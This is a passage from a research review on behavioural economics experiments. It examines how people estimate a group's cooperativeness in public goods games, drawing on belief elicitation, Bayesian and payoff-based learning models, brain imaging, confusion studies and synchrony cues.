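People in one country may contribute less than people in another because they are less willing to match others' contributions, or because they expect others to contribute less. Researchers can compare countries on both using the contribution table and the paid guess. *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) used these two measures with 360 students in four countries, who played the Zurich game once, without feedback.

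| Country | Average belief about others | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.88 | 7.10 |
| United Kingdom | 8.72 | 7.88 |
| Morocco | 6.22 | 4.63 |
| Turkey | 8.38 | 5.65 |

Students in all four countries overestimated how much their fellow students would give. Slow updating can't explain this, because there was only one round. So some of the optimism in Zurich may also have been there from the start.

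Conditional cooperators were about equally common in the four samples. In the average table, students in Morocco and Turkey added about 0.29 tokens for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.44 in the United States and Britain. Weber and colleagues conclude that differences in cooperation come mostly from beliefs. They also cite work by Bigoni and colleagues in Italy, where northerners and southerners were similarly willing to match what others gave, but northerners expected others to give more.

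The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for Morocco than for Turkey. Turkish students gave less than American and British students, but their beliefs were not reliably different. In Weber and colleagues' simulation, beliefs accounted for 37 percent of the gap between the two pairs of countries and attitudes for 14 percent, which leaves about half of it unexplained.

The students also couldn't have based these beliefs on their particular group, since they knew nothing about the other three members. Weber and colleagues think people bring the beliefs from everyday life. In the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, 20 percent of Moroccans and 14 percent of Turks thought most people were trying to take advantage of them, compared with 6 percent of Americans and 5 percent of Britons. A student's first guess about a group may therefore be a guess about people in general, which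 the student can revise only after seeing what the group does.

### Problems with asking

Asking people for their beliefs can change how they play. *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments* (Gächter and Renner, 2010) found that paying players for accurate guesses made their guesses more accurate. But the paid players also tended to contribute more than players who guessed without pay or were not asked to guess. Contributions in experiments such as the Zurich one may therefore be higher than if players had not been asked.

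Kim and colleagues avoided this by collecting all the contributions before asking about beliefs. The drawback is that people who have just kept their money may say they expected little from the others because that makes their choice look reasonable. A small payment for accuracy gives them only a weak incentive not to do this.

People may also assume that others are like themselves. Among students in Kim and colleagues' experiment who had sent the same amount in the trust game, those who returned half of what they received expected about 1.8 tokens more from their groupmates than those who returned nothing. Less trustworthy students tended to underestimate the others' contributions, and more trustworthy students tended to overestimate them. If anything, the way the experimenters formed the groups should have had the opposite effect on their beliefs, because for all five members of a group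 to have high-ranked groupmates, a low-ranked member's groupmates have to rank especially high.

So the link between expecting more and giving more isn't very informative, because a generous person might decide to give 15 tokens and then guess that others will do about the same. Changes in one person's beliefs are better evidence. The students in Kim and colleagues' experiment had the same character in all five groups, but expected much more from some than from others. In Zurich, a student's own intentions can't easily explain why the student's belief moved towards what three randomly chosen people had just given.

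We can't infer why someone contributes from their belief about the group, even if that belief is accurate and honestly reported. Weber and colleagues had their students play a second game in which members could pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing who gave what. The American students' average contribution rose from 7.10 to 8.06 tokens, while their average belief about what others would give barely changed, from 8.88 to 8.89. Fear of punishment could explain this, since students who expect to lose money for giving too little have a reason to give more even if they don't expect others to.

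## Fitted models of how people infer a group's cooperativeness

Researchers can also estimate people's beliefs without asking about them. They write down a rule for how a player forms a belief and acts on it, then adjust a few numbers in the rule to fit one person's choices as closely as possible. If the rule then predicts that person's choices in other games, the person may be using something like it. Khalvati and colleagues built such a model for the volunteer's dilemma.

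### The game

Twenty-nine students at the University of Parma each played 12 games of 15 rounds in groups of five. In each round, every player got 1 unit of money and had three seconds to decide whether to contribute it or keep it. If enough players contributed, all five received 2 units. The threshold was two contributors in some games and four in others, and the students knew which. After each round they saw how many players had contributed, but not who.

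| | Enough players contribute | Too few contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Student contributes | 2 | 0 |
| Student keeps the unit | 3 | 1 |

The students thought they were playing with people in other rooms, but a computer program chose the actions of the other four players. The program imitated people from an earlier experiment, and its players were more likely to contribute if the student had just done so. In the first round they contributed at each student's average rate, so students who assumed that the others were like themselves would have been right at the start.

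When a group needed two contributors, students contributed in 33 percent of rounds and groups reached the threshold in 87 percent. Students contributed more often when the group needed four, in 55 percent of rounds, but groups reached that threshold in 36 percent.

### One number for the whole group

A player who follows the model treats the other four as copies of one average member, who contributes with probability θ. The probability that exactly m of them contribute is:

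P(m) = (number of ways to choose m players from 4) × θᵐ × (1 − θ)⁴⁻ᵐ

The player doesn't know θ, so the model gives him a belief that spreads probability over all its possible values. Khalvati and colleagues use a beta distribution for this, which has two parameters, α and β. Roughly, α is the number of contributions the player has in mind and β the number of refusals. The player's estimate of θ is α / (α + β), and the larger α + β is, the firmer the belief. After a round in which c of the N players contributed, counting the player himself, the new values are:

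α' = γα + c

β' = γβ + N − c

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes older evidence count for less, because the group may be changing. If γ is 1, the model does ordinary Bayesian updating about a group that does not change.

Suppose that γ is 0.97 and only one of the five players contributes. Two players who both start with an estimate of 0.5 can react very differently:

| Starting belief (α, β) | New belief | New estimate of θ | Estimate after 15 such rounds |
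|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1, 1) | (1.97, 4.97) | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Strong (50, 50) | (49.5, 52.5) | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Most of the students were closer to the second player. For most of them, the average of the fitted starting values of α and β was between 40 and 120. The median γ was 0.97. Almost all initially expected two to three of the other four to contribute.

Khalvati and colleagues say that people model the "mind of the group" in this way, but the mind in the model is very simple. The player assumes that the others update as he does, which the calculation represents as a tendency to contribute. That tendency rises when people contribute and falls when they don't, and someone could hold the same kind of belief about a machine.

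### Why a selfish player would contribute

The player in the model cares only about his own money. In any single round, contributing earns him 1 unit less than keeping, unless the group is exactly one contributor short without him. In that case it earns him 1 unit more. If p is the probability that his contribution is decisive:

expected gain from contributing = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

So contributing raises a player's expected earnings from the round only if p is above one half. When the threshold is two, p is the probability that exactly one of the other four contributes, which is 4θ(1 − θ)³. This peaks at about 0.42, when θ is 0.25. When the threshold is four, p is the probability that exactly three of them contribute, which is 4θ³(1 − θ) and has the same peak at θ = 0.75. If a player is unsure about θ, p is an average over the possible values of θ, so it still can't exceed 0.42. A player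 who considered only the current round would therefore never contribute, however cooperative they thought the group was.

This result depends on the model's assumption that the other four players are all equally likely to contribute. Suppose instead that one of them always contributes and the other three never do. Their average rate is 0.25, but if the threshold is two contributors, the player's contribution is decisive every time. Someone who had seen exactly one other contributor in each of ten rounds might well guess this, and would then have a selfish reason to contribute even if only the next round counted. The model cannot represent that guess.

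In the model, a player contributes only to influence later rounds. His contribution is part of c, so it raises his estimate of how much the group will contribute next. Contributing instead of keeping raises the estimate by about 1 percentage point for the player who starts at (50, 50) and by about 14 points for the player who starts at (1, 1). The model calculates these effects over all remaining rounds by working backwards from the last one. It assumes that a player who learns slowly about the group also expects to have little influence on it, although a real person might learn slowly and still expect a lot of influence.

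If the player thinks the group is very uncooperative, he keeps his money, because contributing wouldn't encourage the others enough to reach the threshold. When two contributors are enough, he also keeps it if he thinks the group is very cooperative, whereas a conditional cooperator would contribute. If each of the other four members contributes with probability θ = 0.9, at least two of them contribute 99.6 percent of the time. Even if his free riding lowered θ to 0.8, at least two would still contribute 97 percent of the time.

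When the group needs four contributors, free riding on a cooperative group is riskier. If θ is 0.9, the group succeeds 95 percent of the time when a member contributes and 66 percent when he doesn't. If θ fell to 0.8, it would succeed only 82 percent of the time even with his contribution, so he has a good reason to keep the others contributing. Consistent with this, 23 of the 29 students contributed more often when the threshold was four.

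The model doesn't easily explain how people played at the end of the game. A selfish player who knows that round 15 is the last should keep his money in that round, but the students went on contributing. Khalvati and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that people planned as if the game had 50 rounds. They suggest that this saves people from working out a new plan for every round, and that groups outside the laboratory usually continue to interact. The students may also have contributed out of generosity. Khalvati and colleagues tried valuing the group reward at more than the money it paid, which didn't improve the fit, but that is only one way to represent generosity.

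### How well the model predicts choices

Khalvati and colleagues compared their model with two others. The first was Q-learning, a form of payoff-based learning that tracks a running value for contributing and another for keeping, and picks the option with the higher value. The second was a linear rule that predicts a student's choice from that student's last choice and the number of others who contributed. They tested each model by fitting it to 11 of a student's 12 games and predicting the one left out, repeating this for every game.

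| Model | Correct in the games used for fitting | Correct in held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 84% | 77% |
| Payoff-based learning | 79% | 73% |
| Linear rule | 78% | 47% |

In held-out games, the Bayesian model made about one more correct prediction every two games than payoff-based learning did. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 8 percentage points, so with 29 students the true advantage could be close to zero. But the Bayesian model used fewer adjustable parameters, three per student compared with five for payoff-based learning.

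Even if the Bayesian model fit clearly better, that wouldn't show that tracking the group gave it the advantage, because it differs from the payoff-based model in two ways. It uses the number of contributors rather than only the player's own earnings, and it plans ahead. For example, when the threshold is two, a student who keeps the unit earns 3 whether two or four of the others contributed, so only the Bayesian model treats those rounds differently. A model that used the count but didn't plan, or one that planned using earnings alone, would help to show which difference matters.

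The linear rule's 47 percent accuracy is worse than a coin toss, but it isn't strong evidence against simple rules. Khalvati and colleagues attribute it mainly to the rule's ignoring the threshold. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *A Probabilistic Model of Social Decision Making based on Reward Maximization* (Khalvati, Park and colleagues, 2016), offers a fairer comparison. It fitted a version of the model without γ separately for each threshold, and compared it with a rule that used only the student's own previous choice. In held-out games with a threshold of four, the model was wrong in 18 percent of rounds and the rule in 25 percent. With a threshold of two, the figures were 28 and 29 percent, so a rule that ignored the group entirely did about as well as a model that tracked it. The rule did have an advantage, because it was given the student's actual choice in the previous round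 and the model was not.

There is better evidence that students responded to something during the game. A version of the 2019 model that never updates its starting belief matched only 66 percent of choices. The full model matched 84 percent in fitted games and 77 percent in held-out ones. The 84 percent figure appears to be the right comparison, because the reported confidence interval for the difference is 11 to 23 points. But payoff-based learning matched 79 percent of choices in fitted games, so much of what the version without updating misses could be a response to earnings.

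The fitted model also estimates the probability that the group will succeed in each round, and Khalvati and colleagues report that these predictions were 71 percent accurate. Given the success rates above, always predicting success when the threshold was two and failure when it was four would have been about 75 percent accurate, if both kinds of game were equally common.

### Brain activity during the game

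The students played inside a brain scanner. In the 2016 paper, Khalvati and colleagues used the fitted model to calculate the reward each student should expect in the next round. After students saw a round's result, this expected reward correlated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which other studies link to strategic decisions, and in the left ventral striatum, which responds to rewards. The researchers had chosen these regions in advance and corrected their statistics only for small areas around them.

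The result shows at most that some brain activity correlates with expected reward. A payoff-based learner also expects a reward from each action, and the 2016 paper doesn't test whether those expectations would match the brain activity equally well.

Park, Sestito and colleagues (2019), in *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups*, looked for the belief itself. They analysed 25 of the students, leaving out some who had moved too much in the scanner or had doubted that the other players were real. Their model updates beliefs by prediction error:

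new belief = old belief + rate × (share of the others who just free rode − old belief)

The rate increases when the group's success or failure is surprising. A player in this model weighs the immediate gain from contributing against the group's expected earnings in the remaining rounds. Park and colleagues found that activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex rose as a student expected more free riding. Activity in the temporoparietal junction, which other studies link to thinking about other people's minds, rose as the student expected more contributions.

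This is closer to evidence that the brain tracks a group's cooperativeness, but a student's estimated belief is hard to distinguish from the latest count on the screen. Park and colleagues pass the learning rate through a logistic function, and with their average estimates the belief moves a little over 60 percent of the way to the latest result. They also measured brain activity when that result appeared, so a region that responded only to the latest count would look much like one that kept a running estimate.

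The two models also give different estimates of how quickly the students learned. In Khalvati and colleagues' model, the belief of a player who starts at (50, 50) moves about 5 percent of the way to the latest result, compared with 60 percent in the other model. The students in Zurich who stated their beliefs moved about 40 percent of the way, though in a different game. Each model fitted the Parma choices better than the main alternatives its developers tried, so we can't tell from a good fit how much a student's belief changed after a round. Asking the students for their beliefs during some of the games would have helped to decide between the models.

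Park and colleagues acknowledge that other models of the same data are possible. Khalvati and colleagues say that a model can mimic people's behaviour without the brain implementing it. All these results come from a single experiment with 30 recruits, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Park and colleagues report one test that doesn't depend on their model. In it, a success in the previous three rounds didn't make students more likely to contribute. They take this as a sign that students weren't just repeating what had worked. But a student who learned from payoffs and had earned 3 units by free riding would free ride again, so we wouldn't expect success in general to increase contributions.

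### Matching a group or trying to influence it

*A Bayesian Theory of Conformity in Collective Decision Making* (Khalvati, Mirbagheri and colleagues) extended the model to people who want to agree with their group. A level-0 player estimates what the average member will do and does the same. A level-1 player, as in the volunteer's dilemma model, expects the others to conform and chooses actions that will influence them. A level-2 player expects the others to be level-1 players, and so on.

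They tested these levels on an existing experiment in which 120 people, in groups of four or six, chose between two items, such as a piece of chocolate and an apple. After each round they saw how many people had picked each item. If everyone picked the same one, they all received it and the game ended. After ten rounds without agreement, each further round had a 25 percent chance of ending the game with nothing for anyone.

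Level 0 fitted 83 of the 120 people better than level 1 did. On average it matched 77 percent of choices, compared with 72 percent for level 1 and 62 percent for payoff-based learning. The gap between level 0 and payoff-based learning is much wider than in the volunteer's dilemma, but a payoff-based learner has very little to learn from in this game because nobody earns anything until the group agrees. This also makes the game useful, because it shows that people changed their choices in response to the group before they had received any reward. However, they were following which item was popular, not how willing the others were to give something up.

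In the volunteer's dilemma, level 1 fitted nearly all the students better than level 0 or level 2. Predicted contributions fell towards zero at higher levels. A player who expects the others to free ride in the last round has nothing to gain by encouraging them in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The students contributed much more than the higher levels predicted, so if they were reasoning about the group, they didn't reason through many levels.

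*Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games* (2024) also models players as making Bayesian estimates, but not as pursuing reward. The players infer how contributions are distributed across the group, not just the average, and move towards the group's pattern. A person could therefore judge the group accurately and use that knowledge to fit in, without planning to influence the others or earn more.

A larger experiment tested whether people plan to influence a group. In *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability* (Na, Chung and colleagues, 2021), 48 people in a scanner responded to offers to split 20 dollars. Each offer supposedly came from a different member of a team. Rejecting an offer from one team tended to raise the next offer and accepting it tended to lower it, while the participant's answers had no effect on the other team's offers. Nobody told participants about this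 difference, but they raised the first team's offers to an average of 5.90 dollars, compared with 4.80 dollars for the second.

A model that looked two rounds ahead predicted choices better than one that didn't look ahead, and looking further added little. The main results held up in an online sample of 1,342 people. These results support the idea that people consider how their actions will affect a group later, though over far fewer rounds than the 50 in Khalvati and colleagues' model. But the forward-looking model also fitted better for the team that participants couldn't influence, where they rated their control at 44 out of 100. It fitted better again for 27 other people who knew they were playing a computer. So this kind of planning doesn't require an accurate view of the group, or even a belief that its members have minds.

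Results from pairs are mixed. *Neural implementation of computational mechanisms underlying the continuous trade-off* compared 18 models and found that people anticipated a partner's next move much as a Bayesian learner would, instead of just copying the partner's last move. But *Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decision-making during competition*, which tested 182 people, warns against assuming that such optimal models describe real people and groups.

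### People who barely respond to the group

Khalvati and colleagues fitted separate parameter values to each student but assumed that everyone used the same kind of rule. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) examined 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in ordinary public goods games, where every player saw the others' average contribution after each round. They first sorted players by the shape of their contributions over time, then fitted a model in which a player switches between a cooperative intention and a selfish one.

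Hausladen and colleagues classed about 21 percent of the players as "Switchers", who changed intention almost as often as if they were tossing a coin each round. Their contributions had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of other group members, compared with 0.41 for players who were not Switchers. A model that assumes everyone steadily updates an estimate of the group's cooperativeness would probably describe Switchers poorly.

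Switchers may still have known how cooperative their group was. They made up 41 percent of players in 7-round games, 34 percent in 10-round games, 10 percent in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people try both contributing and withholding at first and settle down later. If so, some Switchers may have been doing this partly to see how the group would react. The types are also fairly rough, since about 27 percent of players in the 10-round games were closer to another type than to the one the method gave them.

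## Experiments that separate news about the group from one's own earnings

A cooperative group pays its members more, so a player who watches only their own earnings can end up behaving like one who watches the group. Suppose a player in the standard four-person game, where each token in the pot returns 0.4 to everyone, raises their contribution from 5 tokens to 10. In the same round, the other three raise their combined contribution from 15 to 30. The player's earnings rise from 23 to 26, so giving more seems to have worked, and the player does it again, even though staying at 5 would have earned 29. An observer would see the player giving more when the others give more, although the player was looking only at their own earnings.

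In the volunteer's dilemma, fitting rival models to the same choices did not distinguish these two kinds of player very well. Experimenters can instead control what news the players get.

### Confused learners

In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) compared several rules that players might follow when they have different amounts of information. One rule, payoff-based learning, helped explain people's choices in all three versions of the game, as the researchers wrote on PsyPost. A rule that judged success by how much the other players earned did not help in any of them.

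The "confused learners" hypothesis, which builds on this, holds that most people want to make money but don't realise at first that contributing loses them money. They start by giving a middling amount and give less as they find out. The rival account is that most players are conditional cooperators who understand the game and give less because the others disappoint them.

In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban quote James Andreoni's 1995 conclusion that social motives and confusion were about equally important. They add that, under Andreoni's design, about 38 percent of the cooperation in rounds six to ten could have come from either.

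### Four kinds of feedback

Burton-Chellew and Guérin had 616 people in Lausanne play nine rounds in 154 fixed groups of four, with the same payoffs as in Zurich. Some groups saw contributions after each round, either each member's or only the average.

| What players saw | Groups | Average fall in giving per round | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 points | 24% |
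| Contributions | 53 | 1.9 points | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 points | 65% |

Players who saw only their earnings went from giving 49 percent of their tokens to 18 percent. Those who saw only contributions went from 47 to 29 percent.

Showing players their earnings as well as contributions made giving fall about 1.5 points a round faster, so at least some players got something from the earnings figure that they had not worked out for themselves. This is evidence against the idea that people in the earnings-only groups worked out the others' average contribution and responded to that. Anyone who can do that calculation can also work out their earnings from contributions, so adding the earnings figure should have made no difference.

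The evidence that showing contributions doesn't affect giving is weaker. Giving fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw contributions than in groups that saw nothing, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 points slower to 2.2 points faster. With only 21 groups in the comparison, the true effect could be as large as the effect of showing earnings.

Seeing contributions might also lead some people to give less, after seeing a low contributor, and others to give more, to set an example. Burton-Chellew and Guérin showed some groups only the average for this reason. Even then, larger responses in opposite directions could cancel out and leave only a small change in average giving. Nine of the 53 groups that saw only contributions gave more at the end than at the start, compared with one of the 40 that saw only earnings.

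Everyone also played one round with three computer players before the main game and another after it. The computers contributed at random, and participants knew that nobody else would gain from what they gave. In the first round, 82 percent of participants gave something, and the average contribution was 8.2 of 20 tokens, or 41 percent. In the second, the average fell to between 27 and 35 percent, depending on the feedback people had received. It fell most among those who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with human groupmates can't easily explain why people gave less to the computers.

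Some of this learning didn't need feedback. People who saw none during the nine rounds also gave the computers 1.75 tokens less than before. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that these people had used the time to think and reread the instructions.

### How much a player can learn from earnings

If people learn from their earnings, they should learn faster when those earnings depend mostly on their own choices. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, turned this into a prediction about published experiments. They measured a player's influence over their own payoff as:

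influence = |1 − m| / (|1 − m| + m(N − 1))

Here m is the marginal per capita return and N is the size of the group. A player with one unit to give loses 1 − m by giving it, and each of the other N − 1 players can add up to m to the player's earnings. The formula gives the player's own share of the total range. When m is 0.4:

group of 3: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 2) = 43 percent

group of 12: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 11) = 12 percent

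In the larger group, the other eleven members' contributions can easily hide the cost of one's own. Raising the return, m, has a similar effect because giving costs less and the others' gifts are worth more. In a group of three with m at 0.8, a player's influence on their own earnings is only 11 percent.

To see how people would learn without knowing about the game, Burton-Chellew and West asked 216 participants in Oxford to put coins into a virtual "black box". Participants knew that the box turned their input into an output using a fixed formula and an element of chance, but not that the "chance" came from other people's coins. When the researchers asked afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five people mentioned anything social, and more than half wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

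In groups of three with m at 0.4, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. The members could not have been disappointed in each other or formed any view of how cooperative the group was. In the two conditions where influence was 11 or 12 percent, contributions ended at just over 50 percent, so on average people learned nothing. However, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* found learning under similarly difficult conditions, including in groups of 12, so people can still learn when influence is low, though it is harder.

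Burton-Chellew and West then collected 237 ordinary public goods games with 17,940 participants. On average, people started by giving 49 percent and gave 2.4 percentage points less each round. Giving fell faster in games where players had more influence. The influence formula predicted the decline better than group size and return did as separate factors. Models in which players dislike inequality, or tolerate free riders for longer when giving does more good, predicted the decline less well than the formula did.

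Two other patterns fit the idea that players start out confused. Giving fell faster when players could see what their groupmates earned, although this would add nothing for someone who understood the payoffs. In ten games where m was above 1, giving everything was best for both the giver and the group, yet giving started at only 66 percent. Neither selfishness nor altruism would explain that if players understood the game.

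These are group averages from other researchers' experiments, so they don't show what any individual was responding to. The poor performance of the social explanations also depends on how Burton-Chellew and West modelled them.

Learning from earnings alone may also be too slow to explain the whole decline. In Lausanne, players who saw only their earnings cut their giving by 31 points in nine rounds. Players in the black box took 16 rounds to make the same cut, although they had more influence (43 percent, versus 33 percent in Lausanne). The Lausanne players, unlike those in the black box, had read the rules and knew they were in a group. Knowing the rules may have helped them interpret their earnings, or they may also have been responding to the group.

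*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information, but concluded that cooperation and its decline do not result purely from confusion. It found that simple learning could not produce the changes in giving that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

### Do players understand the payoffs?

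After the game, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should base their contribution on what the others contribute. The right answer is no, because giving nothing always earns the most. Only 25 percent of participants answered no, while 53 percent said yes and 19 percent said sometimes.

In the first computer round, 86 percent of the people who did not answer correctly gave something to the computers, compared with 69 percent of those who answered correctly. In the second computer round, 49 percent of those who answered correctly still gave. Either some of them had guessed the answer, or this misunderstanding isn't the only reason people give money to a computer.

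The most direct test is to explain the payoffs and see whether people stop giving. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, did this with 93 students in Munich. All the students read the usual instructions, and about half also read an explanation of why contributing nothing maximises their own income whatever the others do.

| | Standard instructions | Best strategies explained |
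|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 60% | 67% |
| Free riders | 12.5% | 18% |
| Average contribution over ten rounds (out of 20) | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Average belief about the others | 10.7 | 8.3 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Without adjusting for other variables, Granulo and colleagues could reliably have detected only a difference in giving of about 3.4 tokens or more, twice the one they found. The experiment does show that people who have just read that giving loses them money will still give more than a third of their tokens. Some may not have understood the explanation, since it didn't improve their scores on the control questions.

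Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more thoroughly and found that people gave more to humans than to computers, and that the mix of types differed between the two. They concluded that social preferences are crucial to giving among humans, and that people may give to computers mainly because of social norms.

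Two letters disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that Wang and colleagues used two different tests of understanding. In the first, participants learned that the others had given 30 tokens and had to say how much they should give to maximise their own benefit. Only 2.5 percent got this wrong in one experiment and 4 percent in the other. In the second test, which an earlier study of confusion had used, participants had to say whether the best amount to give in a particular round depends on what the others give. In the second experiment, 74 percent got this wrong, despite having passed a quiz first.

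Wang and colleagues considered the second question not directly relevant to whether people misunderstood the game. "Yes" could be a reasonable answer for a repeated game, where it can pay to respond to others, but about as many people got the question wrong in the Lausanne version, which specified a single round. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people think their contribution can influence the others within the same round. It seems possible to know that giving nothing pays best when the others give 30 without seeing that it pays best at every other total.

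*Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) objects that Wang and colleagues can't show that training reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. It also notes that trained participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. In Fosgaard and Wengström's own earlier work, the amount of confusion they measured depended on whether they described the game as giving to the pot or taking from it.

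In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't help us interpret past experiments in which players were confused.

Asking people whether they understood the task doesn't help much either, because people who are wrong about the payoffs usually don't know it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 percent of participants said they had not fully understood the task.

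### Conditional giving to computers and random numbers

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports an experiment using Fischbacher and Gächter's contribution table, known as the strategy method, which had seemed to avoid the problem of learning. The 845 participants filled in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers that contributed at random. Seventy-six percent were conditional cooperators with humans, and 69 percent were with computers. Only 7 percent matched humans' contributions and gave nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should.

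In games with computers, participants might not believe that the other players are computers, might treat them like people out of habit, or might wonder who gets the money. The 2022 paper argues that these problems also apply to games with humans. People who follow habits that make no sense with a computer may do the same in a one-off game with strangers, and those who distrust the experimenter may suspect that their human partners are really computers.

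Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, avoided the problem by using only human groups. Their participants filled in four tables, which differed in what the "average" at the top of each column or row stood for:

- what their groupmates had chosen to give
- what three people outside the group had chosen to give, which the experimenters then imposed on the groupmates
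- random amounts, which the experimenters also imposed on the groupmates
- random numbers that had nothing to do with what the groupmates gave

Even in the last case, people gave more as the number got larger. This effect accounted for about two thirds of the usual slope. When Katuščák and Miklánek gave different tables to different people, so that nobody could compare them, the effect accounted for 59 percent of the slope, or 45 percent among those who clearly understood the instructions. The two researchers attribute the effect to confusion and to anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision.

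The difference between the first two tables matters most for whether people perceive their group. The number in the first table is evidence of how generous the groupmates are, but the number in the second isn't, because outsiders chose it. If people were responding to their groupmates' cooperativeness, their giving should have risen more steeply in the first table, but the slopes were almost the same. Most of the conditional giving that confusion and anchoring didn't explain came from a dislike of unequal earnings. So a conditional cooperator may care how much the others put in without caring how cooperative they are.

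### The restart effect

If experimenters unexpectedly announce that a public goods game will start again, giving jumps back up for a while. This is hard to explain with the confused learners hypothesis, since people who have learned that giving loses them money shouldn't forget it because of an announcement.

Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, reproduced the effect and found that it disappeared when contributions were hidden, so that players could not influence each other. It still occurred when people knew they were playing with computers that replicated human decisions. Burton-Chellew concludes that self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs can together explain the effect without altruism.

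A self-interested player who gives after a restart to encourage the others must expect them to notice and respond. Such a player has at least a crude idea of how the group behaves, which makes this explanation different from payoff-based learning. The player is closer to the planner in Khalvati and colleagues' model than to someone putting coins into a black box.

Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, found a restart effect outside the laboratory. They followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, typically of five people, made monthly payments on a joint loan, and all its members lost access to further credit if the group didn't repay in full. Among groups that took another loan, the share of the scheduled payment made within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then rose by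 4.24 points when the new loan began.

Sabin and colleagues argue that learning can't be the main cause. Membership and rules stayed largely the same, so what people had learned about either should have carried over to the next loan. They think motivation wears off and staff revive it by reminding members of their responsibilities before each loan. In interviews, borrowers said groupmates had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying". They also noticed when others stopped making an effort, which Sabin and colleagues think may have discouraged those still paying.

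This shows that cooperation can decline and recover among people who have had years to learn how their group works. It doesn't establish what happens in the laboratory, because the borrowers had chosen each other and even a selfish member could benefit from paying their share if it kept credit available.

### Misreading the payoffs and reading the group

In the experiments on learning, contributions fell even among people who didn't know there were any other players. Falling contributions therefore don't show that players have noticed free riders, although this is a common inference.

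But a player can misunderstand the payoffs and still perceive the group accurately. Burton-Chellew and Guérin didn't ask players how much they expected the others to give, because they worried that the question would prompt people to think about their groupmates. Their experiment therefore can't show whether players who saw contributions accurately estimated how cooperative the group was.

Confusion may even make people pay more attention to the group. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that many participants mistake the game for one with a threshold, where the best choice depends on what others do. Someone who makes that mistake has a selfish reason to work out how cooperative the group is. The 53 percent who answered "yes" to the question about maximising earnings may have been watching their groupmates closely because they misunderstood the game.

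The replies to the hypothesis are better evidence about motives than about perception. In Granulo and colleagues' experiment, students gave about 0.65 tokens more for each extra token they expected from the others, after allowing for the general decline over time. This fits with people acting on an estimate of the group, but generous people may also just assume that others are generous. Kim, Putterman and Zhang's results, which came from students who got no feedback, are still harder to explain by payoff-based learning.

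## Judgement studies of the cues people use

Players in public goods games usually learn about their group from numbers on a screen. Outside the laboratory, people can also watch and listen to the other members, and they often have to judge a group before it has any record of contributions. In the studies below, people judge a group before earning anything from it, so payoff-based learning can't explain their judgements.

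### Groups that act in time

*Synchrony Influences Estimates of Cooperation in a Public-Goods Game* (2024) describes two experiments in which people watched an animated public goods game. The players decided how much to donate, then used a mouse to drag their donations to a shared pot. The observers, 136 adults in each experiment, estimated how much the pot held. One experiment varied whether the players took similar amounts of time to decide, and the other varied whether they moved their donations in time with each other. In both, observers thought the pot held more when the players were in synchrony.

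These observers judged the group as a whole, since they estimated only the total given and not what each player gave. The researchers set the synchrony themselves, so the result shows that people treat synchrony as a sign of cooperation, but not whether it is a reliable one. A group of free riders could also decide at the same time.

Observers may simply see people who act together as more of a unit. *Synchronous motion predicts enhanced perceived human–robot teamwork* lists this as one of the effects of watching synchrony. Seeing a group as a unit wouldn't by itself tell observers whether the group was generous.

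Synchrony is a useful cue only if cooperative groups are more synchronised than uncooperative ones. Most experiments have instead tested whether making people synchronise leads them to cooperate. In *Synchrony and cooperation* (2009), people who had acted in synchrony cooperated more in the economic tasks that followed. *Children in sync* (2024) found that pairs of children who had swung in synchrony did better on tests of cooperation, and that it made no significant difference whether the barrier between them was transparent. If synchrony has this effect, an observer who has just watched a group sing or march together would be right to expect somewhat more cooperation from it.

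It is less clear that an observer could use synchrony to rank groups by how cooperative they are. In *How Moving Together Brings Us Together*, pairs who had moved in phase gave more in a public goods game than control pairs, but how well a pair coordinated accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in giving. This relationship was not statistically significant, though with 33 pairs the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

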